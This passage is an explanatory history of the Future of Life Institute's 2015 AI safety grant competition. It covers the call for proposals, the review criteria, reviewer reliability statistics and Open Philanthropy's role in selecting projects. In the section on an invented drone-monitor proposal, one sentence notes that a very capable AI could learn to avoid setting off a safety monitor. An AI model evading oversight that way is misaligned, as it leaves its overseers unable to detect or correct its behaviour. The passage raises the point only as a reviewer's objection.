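# Peer review in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grant round

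## The 2015 grant round and how grant peer review works

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small volunteer-run non-profit in the Boston area, held an open competition for research grants in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence reliable, controllable and good for people. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winning projects, which were to share about $7 million. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, FLI's web page on the round, calls it the first peer-reviewed grant program on the subject. Open Philanthropy, a larger funder that followed the competition closely and later added money to it, called it the first formal request for proposals in the field. Both claims rest on the word of organizations with a stake in the round.

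The call for proposals, the timetable and the list of winners are public, but FLI never published the names of its reviewers, their scores or the proposals that lost. Any account of how the 300 proposals were reduced to 37 therefore relies partly on inference.

### FLI, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's donation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its founding to 2014. Its president was Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at MIT, and its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Tegmark wrote in its 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, that almost everyone at the institute worked for free. Richard Mallah, one of the most active volunteers, had a full-time job at a software company. FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 89 percent of it on AI research grants. Judging by the other shares in the report, peer review cannot have cost much more than 2 percent of that total,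 or about $60,000.

The institute's first conference met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its 79 attendees included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's general counsel, university computer scientists, economists and legal scholars. The sessions covered AI and the economy, the route to human-level AI, the law of autonomous systems and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass human ability. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, as a speaker in the intelligence explosion session. FLI did not admit journalists, and participants could not share each other's remarks without permission.

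Soon afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", together with a longer document of research priorities. More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of the year. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, whose director Nick Bostrom had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference, said the two texts reflected many of the priorities discussed there. The priorities document became the basis of the grant program, so the conference helped determine what FLI would fund as well as helping to raise the money.

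The money came from Musk, who gave $10 million. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which counted Musk among its advisors, reported the gift on 15 January (CSER, 2015). Musk's stated reason was the open letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adding that he agreed with them. Tax records show that the $10 million came from his foundation, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*. FLI meant to spend about $6 million on the 2015 round and keep the other $4 million for whichever research areas turned out most promising. It was required to pay out the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years.

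FLI issued its request for proposals (RFP) on 22 January, a week after the news of the gift. An RFP is a public call in which a funder states what research it will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge the applications. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered two types of award. A project grant, of about $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small team for up to three years, and a center grant, of about $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a new research center. Reviewers would ask whether a proposal was "topical" and "impactful", terms that FLI explained in detail. Communications of the ACM, a magazine that computer scientists in all fields read, carried a notice of the call, which therefore reached people who had never worked on AI safety.

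### How grant peer review works

Research funders receive more applications than they can fund, and the people who control the money seldom know the science well enough to choose among them. The usual solution, in the words of *Negotiating science funding*, is to "let the community decide". The funder publishes a call for proposals and sends the applications to outside experts, called external reviewers, who score them independently against the criteria in the call. A review panel then meets, uses the scores as a starting point, discusses the cases where opinions differ, and ranks the proposals. The funder pays from the top of the ranking down until the money runs out, at a point called the funding line.

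Funders vary this scheme. *A new approach to grant review assessments* reports that 64 percent of the largest funders clearly had experts discuss and score all qualifying proposals at a meeting, while others relied on separate reviews of each proposal or on something else. *Role, function, and expectations of research funding committees* explains that some panels decide which proposals get money, while others only advise whoever makes the final decision. FLI's panel had a strong role on paper, since its final ranking would "determine the grant winners" and it could also change budgets.

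Grant reviewers have to predict whether proposed work will succeed and whether it will matter if it does, while journal referees examine finished work. Referees can also ask for changes, but grant applicants usually get no chance to revise. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* cites recent evidence that researchers trust grant review less than manuscript review.

FLI had a fairly plain reason to use peer review. Its RFP invited proposals on mathematical proofs about software, the liability of autonomous vehicles, labor markets and the control of weapons, and no small group of volunteers could have judged all of that alone. Outside reviewers supplied the missing knowledge at little cost. The familiarity of peer review probably helped too. FLI wanted established academics to apply, including many who had never thought of their work as AI safety, and it promised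 them confidential expert review like that used by the major US science agencies. An academic who distrusted a new institute with a famous donor might still trust that procedure. That trust depends on the premise, stated in *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, that assessment by peers keeps funding decisions tied to merit.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of how far reviewers agree, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It reports agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. A common threshold for "good" reliability is 0.75. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found far lower figures for a single reviewer, such as 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National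 Science Foundation and 0.29 at one Norwegian funder, even after that funder had tried to raise reliability.

Averaging several reviewers helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.29, three reviewers bring R to about 0.55, and eight are needed to pass 0.75. Across the range of figures that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, the number needed runs from 6 to 15. Few funders can obtain that many reviews per proposal. Eight reviews for each of nearly 300 initial proposals would have meant about 2,400 reviews, or 150 for each of the 16 grant reviewers FLI counted in its annual report. A first screening needs less precision than a final ranking because its main task is to remove weak applications, but it can still reject strong proposals by chance.

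All this is harder in a field with few specialists. In early 2015 hardly any academics worked on AI safety under that name, and those who did were the most likely applicants or their colleagues. One way around the shortage is to recruit reviewers from the wider research community, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes this as a common feature of grant review in general. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of questions and answers for applicants, described the first round's external reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry. FLI did not name them, which is normal practice. A professor of machine learning can tell whether a plan for detecting a model's errors is competent. But FLI also wanted to know whether the plan would help with systems far more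 capable than any that existed in 2015, and the professor may have had no more practice at judging that than anyone else.

The opposite approach is to have the applicants judge one another, since they at least know the subject. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried this in 2024 alongside its ordinary panel, in a call for the humanities and social sciences. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the two processes on the same 140 proposals. Ten qualified for funding on the applicants' scores and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about one, so the two groups' judgements had something in common, though not very much. Applicants also have an obvious reason to mark down their rivals, and the trial's designers had to guard against that.

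More specialists might not have made FLI's scores dependable. Hesselberg and colleagues, who studied Norwegian data, expected reviewers picked for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than general panel members did, but found that they agreed slightly less. This doesn't necessarily make specialists worse judges, because two people who know a subject well may notice different things in the same proposal, and a panel can use both observations. But it suggests that even with enough specialists, chance would have played a large part in the 2015 round's decisions near the funding line.

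### The timetable

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the competition, from call to announcement, in just over five months. Most of the dates below come from FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), but the invitation date is the one FLI planned in the RFP.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 January 2015 | FLI releases the RFP |
| 1 March | Deadline for initial proposals |
| About 21 March | FLI invites selected applicants to submit full proposals |
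| 17 May | Deadline for full proposals |
| Late June | The review panel meets |
| 1 July | FLI announces its grant recommendations |
| July and August | Due diligence on the recommended grants |
| 1 September | Grants start |
| 31 August 2016 | One-year grants end |
| 31 August 2018 | Multi-year grants end |

Applicants had 38 days to write the initial proposal, which consisted of a summary of 300 to 1,000 words, a draft budget and the CV of the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who would lead the project. Those FLI invited to continue had about eight weeks to write the full proposal, which could run to 15 pages for a project and 20 for a center. The reviewers had the tightest schedule, because outside experts had to read and assess every full proposal in the roughly six weeks between the 17 May deadline and the panel's meeting in late June. Open Philanthropy was otherwise pleased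 with the round, but thought that a longer schedule and more advance planning would have made parts of it go more smoothly, especially communication with applicants.

The grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account held at a charity, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. According to the US Internal Revenue Service, the charity takes legal control of each gift to such a fund, while the donor or the donor's representative may advise on its use. FLI collected the applications, organized the reviews and advised the fund on what to pay, and the fund made the grants.

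### Open Philanthropy's interest in the round

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In March 2015, while FLI was screening the initial proposals, Open Philanthropy named risks from AI as a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks. Howie Lempel, its program officer for that area, had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Open Philanthropy worked closely with FLI from the announcement of the RFP onwards.

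Open Philanthropy had several reasons to get involved. It saw the RFP as the first set of grant opportunities meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and so as a rare chance to help a field at its start. It wanted strong proposals to get money. It also wanted academic applicants to feel that they had not wasted their time, since a talented researcher who had a bad experience might not come back. If good proposals were going to fail for lack of funds, it was ready to consider paying for some of them, and it eventually contributed $1,186,000. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) adds that Open Philanthropy hoped that being a potential funder would let it take more part in the process than FLI would otherwise have had reason to allow.

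FLI let Open Philanthropy's staff see all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's meeting in late June. Much of what outsiders can know about the selection comes from the two accounts that Open Philanthropy published afterwards, in 2015 and 2017. FLI staff read both before publication, and Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the round, so the criticisms in these accounts probably deserve more weight than the praise.

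## What reviewers were asked to judge

In its RFP, the Future of Life Institute required proposals to be "topical", which depended on their subject, and "impactful", which depended on how much good they would do for the money. Applicants for a project grant had 300 to 500 words to argue that their proposal was both.

### The topical test

To be on topic, research had to aim to make AI more robust or more beneficial. Research aimed at making AI more capable, which FLI called the standard goal, was ineligible. In computer science, FLI suggested work on verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not still behave in unwanted ways), security against manipulation, and human control of a running system. Its suggestions outside computer science included the legal liability of autonomous systems, labor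 market forecasts, and summer schools for graduate students.

Robustness and capability are harder to separate than this wording implies. A self-driving car that stops misreading road signs in the rain is both more robust and more capable, and its manufacturer would pay for the improvement. FLI's test depended on a project's focus, so reviewers had to judge an applicant's aims from a short summary.

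Among eligible proposals, FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI robust and beneficial even if it came to greatly exceed its abilities at the time. Applicants could qualify for this priority either by working directly on advanced future AI or by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step toward solving a long-term one. Communications of the ACM quoted both options in its notice of the call.

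That option let conventional computer science compete with research on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. FLI's email, which a member of the LessWrong forum posted under the title *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, included these examples: making machine learning systems easier to interpret, making high-confidence statements about how AI systems will behave, and ensuring that autonomous systems "fail gracefully". A researcher can work on any of these without having an opinion about superintelligence. A specialist in program verification could therefore apply without changing fields, as long as she argued that her proofs would matter later.

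Reviewers could do little to check whether a solution would carry over in this way. A proof about an autopilot, for example, relies on an exact description of the autopilot, but a future system that keeps learning while it operates may have no such description. Depending on how strict they were, reviewers could have given priority to nearly any sound work on reliability or to almost none of it.

FLI expected, "very roughly", to spend 50 percent of the $6 million on computer science ($3 million), 20 percent on policy ($1.2 million), 15 percent on law, ethics and economics together ($900,000), and 15 percent on education ($900,000). The policy share would have paid for one large center or two small ones, and FLI invited applications for center grants on AI policy. Such a center would compare possible policies by criteria such as enforceability, and would forecast how AI would develop under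 each. FLI meant to adjust the percentages to the number and quality of applications, so the review panel might have to compare proposals as different as a summer school and a new method of proof.

### The impactful test

Reviewers had to rate each proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar. FLI listed eight factors for them to consider but did not weight them. It introduced the list with "such as", so reviewers could also consider other factors. The second column of the table is an interpretation.

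| Factor in the RFP | Whom or what it tends to favor |
|---|---|
| Intellectual merit, rigor and originality | Established researchers on rigor; originality is open to anyone |
| High product of likelihood of success and importance if successful | Risky projects with a large possible payoff |
| Likelihood of opening fruitful new lines of inquiry | Novel projects |
| Feasibility in the time available | Projects that use proven methods |
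| Qualifications of the PI and team for the topic | Established researchers |
| Part the grant may play in career development | Junior researchers |
| Cost effectiveness | Tightly budgeted projects |
| Potential to reach the wider community and the public | Good communicators |

The second factor made the most room for risk. For example, a project with a 5 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit would have an expected benefit of 5 units, slightly more than the 4 expected from a safer project with an 80 percent chance of producing 5. But if the riskier project cost $400,000 and the safer one $100,000, the expected benefit per $100,000 would be 1.25 units for the riskier project and 4 for the safer one. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned applicants that an inappropriately high budget could make a proposal too expensive to compete.

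Risky projects would again have been at a disadvantage if reviewers had scored each factor separately and added the scores. The second factor includes the chance of success, and feasibility and the team's qualifications are also largely estimates of that chance, so a risky project would lose points three times for one weakness. A reviewer who made a single overall estimate of impact would count the weakness once, which seems closer to what FLI intended.

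Reviewers considered applicants' qualifications, which put newcomers at a disadvantage, but FLI tried not to shut them out. Anyone could be a principal investigator, with or without academic credentials, and applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because FLI wanted researchers to enter areas that were new to them.

None of the eight factors mentions safety, probably because FLI took the list from a program that funded physics. Only the word "positive" in "expected positive impact" implied it, so a reviewer using the list could have given a proposal high marks without asking whether it would make AI safer.

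### The precedent in physics

Tegmark had run a grant program before. Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005) reported that he launched the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in October 2005 with money from the John Templeton Foundation, which promotes reconciling science and religion. FQxI's *Our Team* names him and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, as the institute's founders. FQxI's *Zenith Grants* lists rounds in 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2013, before FLI held its own. The money went partly through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as FLI's later did.

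FQXi's procedure was much the same as FLI's. Foster (2010), in *(Guest Post) FQXi*, invited physicists to send little more than a one-page summary and a rough budget. A panel of outside experts would then choose which applicants should write full proposals.

FLI almost certainly adapted its text from FQxI's call for research on the "Physics of Information", which is the closest match in wording. FQxI announced that call, which had a January 2013 deadline, in the American Physical Society's *The Quantum Times* (2012), before FLI's RFP. Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, a longer third-party copy, has the same eight factors as FLI's RFP, in the same order and nearly the same words, and the same promise of peer review like that of the major US agencies. FQxI's *FAQs* still has seven of the eight factors, which suggests that the copy is accurate. FLI's RFP also refers reviewers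 of full proposals to criteria in "Section III", although its own criteria are in Section II. This looks like a leftover from FQxI's call, which cites Section III.

FQxI had rated proposals by "expected scientific impact per dollar", and FLI replaced "scientific" with "positive". FLI also removed a phrase about contributions to basic science from the second factor. The larger change concerned unconventional research. FQxI required a proposal to be topical, "foundational" (bearing on the ultimate nature of reality) and "unconventional", and applicants had to argue for all three in their summaries. FLI kept only the first as a named test. It moved the language about unconventional research to a paragraph after the eight factors and did not ask applicants to address it in the summary.

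The 2013 FQxI round made 37 awards, the same number as FLI's. According to the University of Waterloo's *IQC researchers awarded FQXi grant* (2013), FQxI chose them from 211 initial applications, a success rate of about 18 percent, compared with about 12 percent at FLI.

### Agency-style review for projects that agencies would not fund

FLI had promised to review proposals the way funding agencies do, but it also wrote that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally not be a good candidate for money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the military research agency DARPA or corporate laboratories, "and vice versa".

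FLI could answer that an agency's procedure is separate from the question the agency asks its reviewers. If NSF asks which projects will most reliably advance computer science, and FLI asks which will do the most good per dollar, the same professors may rank the same proposals differently. Aguirre had defended FQxI on similar grounds in a 2006 post on the blog Cosmic Variance. He wrote that national funders tend to support fairly proven methods that are likely to advance science along known routes. He saw nothing wrong with that, but thought it left some interesting questions unfunded.

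Aguirre also admitted that good unconventional work is hard to spot. A commenter had mentioned Kenneth Wilson's work on the renormalization group, a way of relating a physical system's behavior at different scales, which changed how physicists think. Aguirre said FQxI would gladly have funded it, but he thought they might have had trouble telling beforehand that it was more than a technical advance. FLI's reviewers had the same difficulty, and they presumably applied the standards of their own fields.

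FQxI's first awards suggest that the problem was real. In *Foundational Questioners Announced*, the physicist Sean Carroll praised the list but could see almost all of the projects getting money from NSF, the Department of Energy or NASA, though perhaps with more difficulty. This is one person's impression, but he had kept his distance from the program because of the Templeton money and had no award to defend. FQxI had formally required projects to be unconventional, which FLI did not. The agencies were also open to some risk. NSF added a review criterion for "Breakthrough Proposals" to its 2013 competition in information and intelligent systems.

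A reviewer who applied FLI's sentence strictly would have had to reject much of the research that FLI itself listed as on topic, since agencies already funded work on verification and computer security. FLI probably meant the sentence as guidance, because it wrote "generally" and allowed for "inevitable overlaps". But it did not explain how much reviewers should mark down a proposal for the kind of work NSF might fund.

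### Research recast to fit the call

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was offering six million dollars for research on a new subject, which was likely to attract applicants seeking money for established AI research. Its questions page included a hypothetical applicant who asked whether he could "repackage" his usual, fairly mainstream AI research. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded one by mistake.

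In the first round, reviewers had only a summary, a budget description of up to 200 words, and a CV with a full list of publications. A reviewer might well be suspicious if the proposed methods were those of the applicant's last five papers and safety came up only in the opening and closing sentences. But FLI was also inviting people with no record in safety to apply their skills to it. A researcher who sincerely applied an old method to safety would have submitted much the same summary and CV as one who had only changed how they described their work. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to know whether the work would be different without FLI's money, which is hard to show in 500 words.

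Reviewers also could not simply reject work that was already under way. In a LessWrong discussion of the call, Kaj Sotala wrote that he had too many ideas to choose from, including an existing plan for research on how AI might learn human concepts. He was advised to pick whichever idea he could most strongly argue was topical and impactful, and to submit the concept-learning plan at once, since it was basically finished. He did so, and FLI invited him to the second round. The plan already suited the call, so this was not fishing. But the advice to choose the idea with the best case under FLI's two headings was just as useful to someone whose research did not suit the call.

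Full proposals gave reviewers better evidence because applicants had to explain how the project fit into their present research program and list all their current and pending funding. Reviewers could therefore see whether another funder was already paying for something similar. FLI also made renewal of multi-year grants depend on annual reports, which gave it a chance to correct mistakes. The main effect of this rule may have been to discourage some people from applying.

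### An invented proposal

In an invented proposal, a professor who has spent ten years on the reliability of aircraft software asks for $240,000 over three years, mostly to employ a doctoral student. She wants to build a monitor for delivery drones whose steering program has learned from examples. When a drone's surroundings differ too much from those examples, the monitor will switch control to a simpler program that she can prove will land the drone safely. She will give the software away. In her last paragraph, she argues that much more capable AI systems will also need this kind of fallback.

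Her project passes the basic topical test, although landing safely also makes a drone a better product. Her claim to priority depends on the last paragraph. A reviewer might object that a very capable AI could learn to avoid setting off the monitor, or could do harm in familiar surroundings, where the monitor has nothing to detect. On impact, she does well on rigor, feasibility, qualifications and cost, and the student's job helps with career development. She does less well on new lines of inquiry. The project's possible appeal to NSF also counts against it here. The monitor resembles her earlier work, so a suspicious reviewer could say the proposal recasts old research, though a sympathetic one could see it as the kind of first step FLI had asked for.

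Suppose two reviewers agree that she has a 60 percent chance of success, and that success would be worth 1 unit of benefit for drones and another 100 if the method carries over to advanced AI. One reviewer puts the chance of its carrying over at 30 percent and the other at 1 percent. The first then expects 0.6 × (1 + 0.30 × 100) = 18.6 units from the grant, and the second expects 0.6 × (1 + 0.01 × 100) = 1.2. Their estimates of impact per dollar differ by a factor of more than 15, although they agree about everything an expert on aircraft software would be qualified to judge.

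## The first round: screening about 300 short proposals

The professor with the drone monitor would have had to submit her initial proposal by the end of 1 March 2015. By 30 March, FLI's reviewers had screened about 300 proposals, and FLI had invited about a quarter of the applicants, or roughly 75, to write full ones. It rejected the other 225 or so based on a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. Of the roughly 75 applicants invited, 37 won grants, or about half.

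### What an initial proposal contained

FLI wanted the initial proposal to take little time to prepare. Applicants had to give only an approximate total budget and explain how they would spend it. In their CVs, they had to highlight up to five representative publications, and those who had already published on the proposed topic could add up to five more. Applicants for a center grant also sent short biographies of their co-investigators. Nobody needed a host institution until the second round.

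In its RFP, the Future of Life Institute advised applicants to state what they would produce and when, such as a piece of software after the second year, because this would make a project's impact easier to judge. In a 500-word summary, such a schedule left less room to argue that the project was topical and impactful. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were unsure which types of research were eligible, so reviewers probably saw a fair number of off-topic proposals.

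The first stage required only a short proposal, so people could apply before they had made up their minds. Kaj Sotala, the applicant with the plan on concept learning, wrote in the comments on *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants* that he doubted his ability to do rigorous technical work. He thought he might apply anyway and decide later, since the first stage didn't commit him to anything. He also considered writing up all his ideas and letting FLI choose.

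The rules allowed a PI to submit several initial proposals, but FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each PI or "closely associated group of applicants". If two proposals from the same PI were good enough, FLI had to drop one. It evidently did not treat an institute as one group, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that works on AI safety, won two grants under different PIs.

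Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. In its annual report, FLI put the total at $105 million and wrote that "300 researchers" had requested it. FLI didn't clearly distinguish proposals from applicants, and there may have been more proposals because one person could apply more than once. The average request was about $350,000 on the higher total. Center proposals, which could ask for three times as much as the largest project grants, must have raised that average, so a typical project probably asked for less. Applicants requested about 17 times the $6 million that FLI had to give.

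### From the deadline to the invitations

FLI had planned to send its invitations on or about 21 March, 20 days after the deadline. Tegmark reported on 30 March that it had invited "roughly the strongest quarter", but he did not say when. If FLI sent the invitations only that day, applicants had 48 days for the full proposal instead of the planned eight weeks. Three days after Tegmark's report, Galef (2015) repeated the news in *April 2015 Newsletter* but described those invited only as "roughly a quarter" of the applicants.

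Tegmark's word "strongest" suggests that FLI ranked the proposals, or at least sorted them into better and worse. FLI did not publish the scale reviewers used, how many people read each proposal, or whether the reviewers discussed them together. It is also unclear who decided which proposals advanced. The RFP assigned the first round to "a review panel assembled by FLI" and mentioned external peer review only for full proposals, but FLI's questions page refers to external reviewers in the first round as well. The panel and the external reviewers may have been the same people, or outside experts may have sent in opinions and a smaller group may have drawn up the list.

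Funding 75 proposals at the average request would have cost about $26 million, more than four times the available money. FLI therefore invited far more applicants than it could pay for, leaving real choices for the second round. It probably didn't start with a fixed number of invitations, because it asked Open Philanthropy how much money it might add before deciding how many people to invite.

The Future of Life Institute had told applicants for project grants that it would generally give no significant feedback on initial proposals, though it was likely to give some to applicants for centers. Project applicants rejected in March therefore probably seldom knew why. Knowing whether the reviewers had found the work weak or merely off topic would have greatly helped a professor decide whether to apply to a later call.

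### Who the reviewers were

FLI mentioned its first-round reviewers, who were experts in AI, law and economics, as an example of how it chose people by expertise, so its list of fields may be incomplete. The list doesn't include policy or education, although FLI expected to spend about a third of its money on those two fields. It also doesn't include specialists in the safety of advanced AI, although some of the AI experts may have been interested in it.

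The reviewers seem not to have publicized their work. Academics often list reviewing for funders on their CVs, since universities count it as service to the profession, but no known CV mentions this round. The only publicly named reviewer is Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Anthropic. His name is public only because Open Philanthropy, which he advised, published it.

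The number of first-round reviewers is almost as uncertain as their names. FLI did not say whether the 16 grant reviewers in its annual report covered both rounds. They could be everyone who reviewed that year or only the panel that met in June, in which case the first-round team may have been larger or smaller.

### What the workload allowed

If all 16 took part in the first round and divided 300 proposals evenly, each person would have had about 19 to read. If every proposal was read three times, each person would have had about 56. If only half took part, these loads would double to about 38 and 113.

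The proposals were short, so even the larger loads were possible. A reviewer could read a summary and budget twice and look through the CV in about 15 minutes. At that pace, 19 proposals take under five hours, 56 take 14 hours and 113 take about 28 hours, spread over three or four weeks in the middle of a university term. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, called the expert review "grueling". That description fits 56 proposals better than 19, though he was writing in July and presumably had the full proposals in mind too.

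In fifteen minutes, a reviewer can see whether a project is on topic, whether the plan makes sense, and whether the applicant has done competent work before, but can't look up earlier research on the problem or work out whether a method could do what the applicant claimed. More time would have been of limited help, because a 500-word summary left out most of what a careful reviewer would want to check.

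An even division also assumes that any reviewer could judge any proposal. A proposal about liability for autonomous vehicles needs to be reviewed by lawyers, and if FLI had only two, it could not have gotten three expert reviews of it. Computer science has the same problem on a smaller scale, since someone who proves theorems about software may know little about machine learning.

A rough calculation shows how many good proposals a screening like this could lose. It assumes that FLI's reviewers were as consistent as the Norwegian funder's, with a reliability of 0.29 for one reading and 0.55 for three. The "best" 75 proposals are those that an unlimited number of such reviewers would rank highest on average. A proposal's actual score correlates with that ideal ranking at the square root of the reliability, or about 0.54 for one reading and 0.74 for three. The results below also assume that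 scores follow a bell curve and that the top quarter of proposals goes through.

| | One reading | Three readings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the best 75 that advance | About 38 | About 47 |
| Chance that the 15th best of 300 advances | About 60 percent | About 79 percent |

On these assumptions, FLI would have rejected between a third and a half of the 75 best proposals. Choosing at random would have kept only about 19 of them, so even a single reading is much better than chance. The reliability figure comes from a different funder, and FLI's reviewing may have been more or less reliable. Even so, a screening this quick probably missed more than a handful of the best proposals.

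### Amodei's 11 proposals

At Open Philanthropy, Howie Lempel also read the initial proposals, with help from Amodei, a technical advisor whom it regularly consulted on AI grants. Other staff looked over some of the applications. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the fullest version of Open Philanthropy's first account, they concluded from this reading that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals if it had only $6 million.

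Near the end of the first round, Open Philanthropy raised the possibility of a grant and got the chance to comment on who should advance. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and FLI advanced 10 of them. Of those 10, four won grants and the review panel rejected four. The panel either rejected the other two or never considered them because the applicants had withdrawn; Open Philanthropy's notes did not show which.

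Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the 10 would have reached the second round without Amodei. If that is right, he was responsible for about 13 percent of the invitations and 4 of the 37 grants. One reader had this much influence in a competition with 300 entries because he spoke up at the right moment about a few proposals near the cut, where a single strong opinion could decide the outcome.

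Four of these 10 proposals won grants, compared with about 33 of the other 65 (40 percent against 51 percent). With only 10 cases, a gap of that size means very little. If the other reviewers really had been about to drop the 10, and the screening had reliably separated good proposals from bad ones, the 10 should have done much worse in the second round than the rest. Amodei may have had a good eye for proposals that the others had underrated. Or the last proposals in and the first ones out may have differed little in quality, as the calculation above suggests, in which case another reader with different tastes might have rescued a different 10 and done about as well.

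Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably helped. That is reasonable, but the second round did not independently test his judgment, because he also sat on the review panel. FLI also had a reason to listen to him in March, since it hoped for money from the organization he advised. Still, it turned down one of his 11, so his word was not final.

Open Philanthropy said it was "not certain" that the 10 proposals would have failed without him. To be certain, it would have needed to know what FLI's list looked like before he spoke. In the same document, it wrote that his input had possibly led FLI to fund some projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, but later called it reasonable to "largely attribute" the funding of all four to Open Philanthropy's involvement.

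Open Philanthropy was even less sure whether the change was an improvement. It could not confidently predict what the four projects would achieve, and it thought it possible, though unlikely, that he had also kept money from projects that would have harmed the field. He was probably a net benefit, according to Lempel and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI who had helped FLI run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy. Both had watched him at the panel's meetings and thought his contribution valuable. Open Philanthropy did not name the four projects because it wanted to discuss the round frankly without damaging anyone's reputation. As a result, outsiders cannot compare their results with those of the other 33.

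It is also unknown whether anyone lost a place because of him. FLI was still deciding how many people to invite, so it may have made the list longer to fit the 10 proposals. If it kept to a fixed number instead, they displaced 10 others, and those applicants never learned of it.

### The poll of reviewers

When FLI asked Open Philanthropy roughly how much it was likely to contribute, FLI also shared an estimate, based on a poll of the reviewers, of how many initial proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and thought they were strong overall, but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's information had implied.

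Open Philanthropy connected this with a conflict in FLI's position. As a partner in finding the best research, FLI had reason to be open about weaknesses, but it was also asking Open Philanthropy for money and so had reason to make the proposals look good. Open Philanthropy wrote that it first noticed this tension while evaluating the first round. It did not accuse FLI of inflating the number.

The gap may have more innocent explanations. Open Philanthropy described the estimate as one of "high quality" proposals, while its own complaint was about "very strong" ones, so some of the gap may be a difference in wording. A professor might also call a proposal excellent because it was good computer science, while Open Philanthropy cared more about how much it would help make advanced AI safe.

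The poll could also have overstated the number of very strong proposals even if no reviewer exaggerated. Suppose 16 reviewers read 56 proposals each, so that every proposal had three readers, and each reviewer called five of them very strong, for a total of 80 votes. If the three readers of a proposal always agreed, about 27 proposals would receive votes. If they never agreed, 80 proposals would, each with a vote from only one of its three readers. The less reviewers agree, the more proposals count as very strong when one vote is enough. FLI published neither the questions nor the answers, so whether it counted this way is unknown.

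An estimate that was too high could have led Open Philanthropy to offer more money than the proposals deserved, and FLI to invite more people to spend weeks on full proposals with little chance of funding. Open Philanthropy guarded against the first danger by reading the proposals itself. The disagreement was about the highest-ranked proposals. In a later assessment of FLI, Open Philanthropy wrote that the call had produced "an unexpectedly high number of strong proposals". This is compatible with its complaint, since it may have expected few strong proposals in January and too many after seeing the poll.

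### Applicants' concern about the panel

Open Philanthropy's technical advisors heard that some applicants were concerned about the review panel's composition, and Lempel passed this on to FLI. Open Philanthropy mentioned the concern briefly two years later, but did not report how many applicants shared it, what their objection was, or which round it involved. The applicants may have been thinking of the panel that would meet in June. As far as is known, none of them complained publicly.

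One can guess at the objection from the range of applicants. A machine learning researcher might have feared that the panel was preoccupied with superintelligence, while someone who worked on superintelligence might have expected professors who thought the subject was silly. Because the field was so small, applicants might also have suspected that a rival was on the panel. Such worries are hard to settle when reviewers are anonymous, because applicants have only rumor to go on and the funder cannot answer them without giving names. FLI could have published a breakdown of the panel by field without identifying anyone, and its short description of the first-round reviewers gave some of this information.

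Open Philanthropy thought that Lempel's input had improved FLI's communications with applicants. It did not report that FLI changed the panel's membership in response.

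## The second round: full proposals, panel ranking and the funding line

The roughly 75 finalists had until 17 May to write full proposals, and the review panel met in late June to rank them. By then Open Philanthropy had told FLI to expect at least $1 million on top of Musk's $6 million, but had not settled on a sum. The panel therefore probably began ranking without knowing exactly how many projects FLI could afford.

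### What finalists had to submit

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required a research description of up to 15 pages (20 for a center), a 200-word abstract for an academic journal, and a 200-word summary for laypeople. The budget had to cover the whole life of the grant in detail, and FLI preferred that a university's grants officer draft it. Every senior team member sent a CV.

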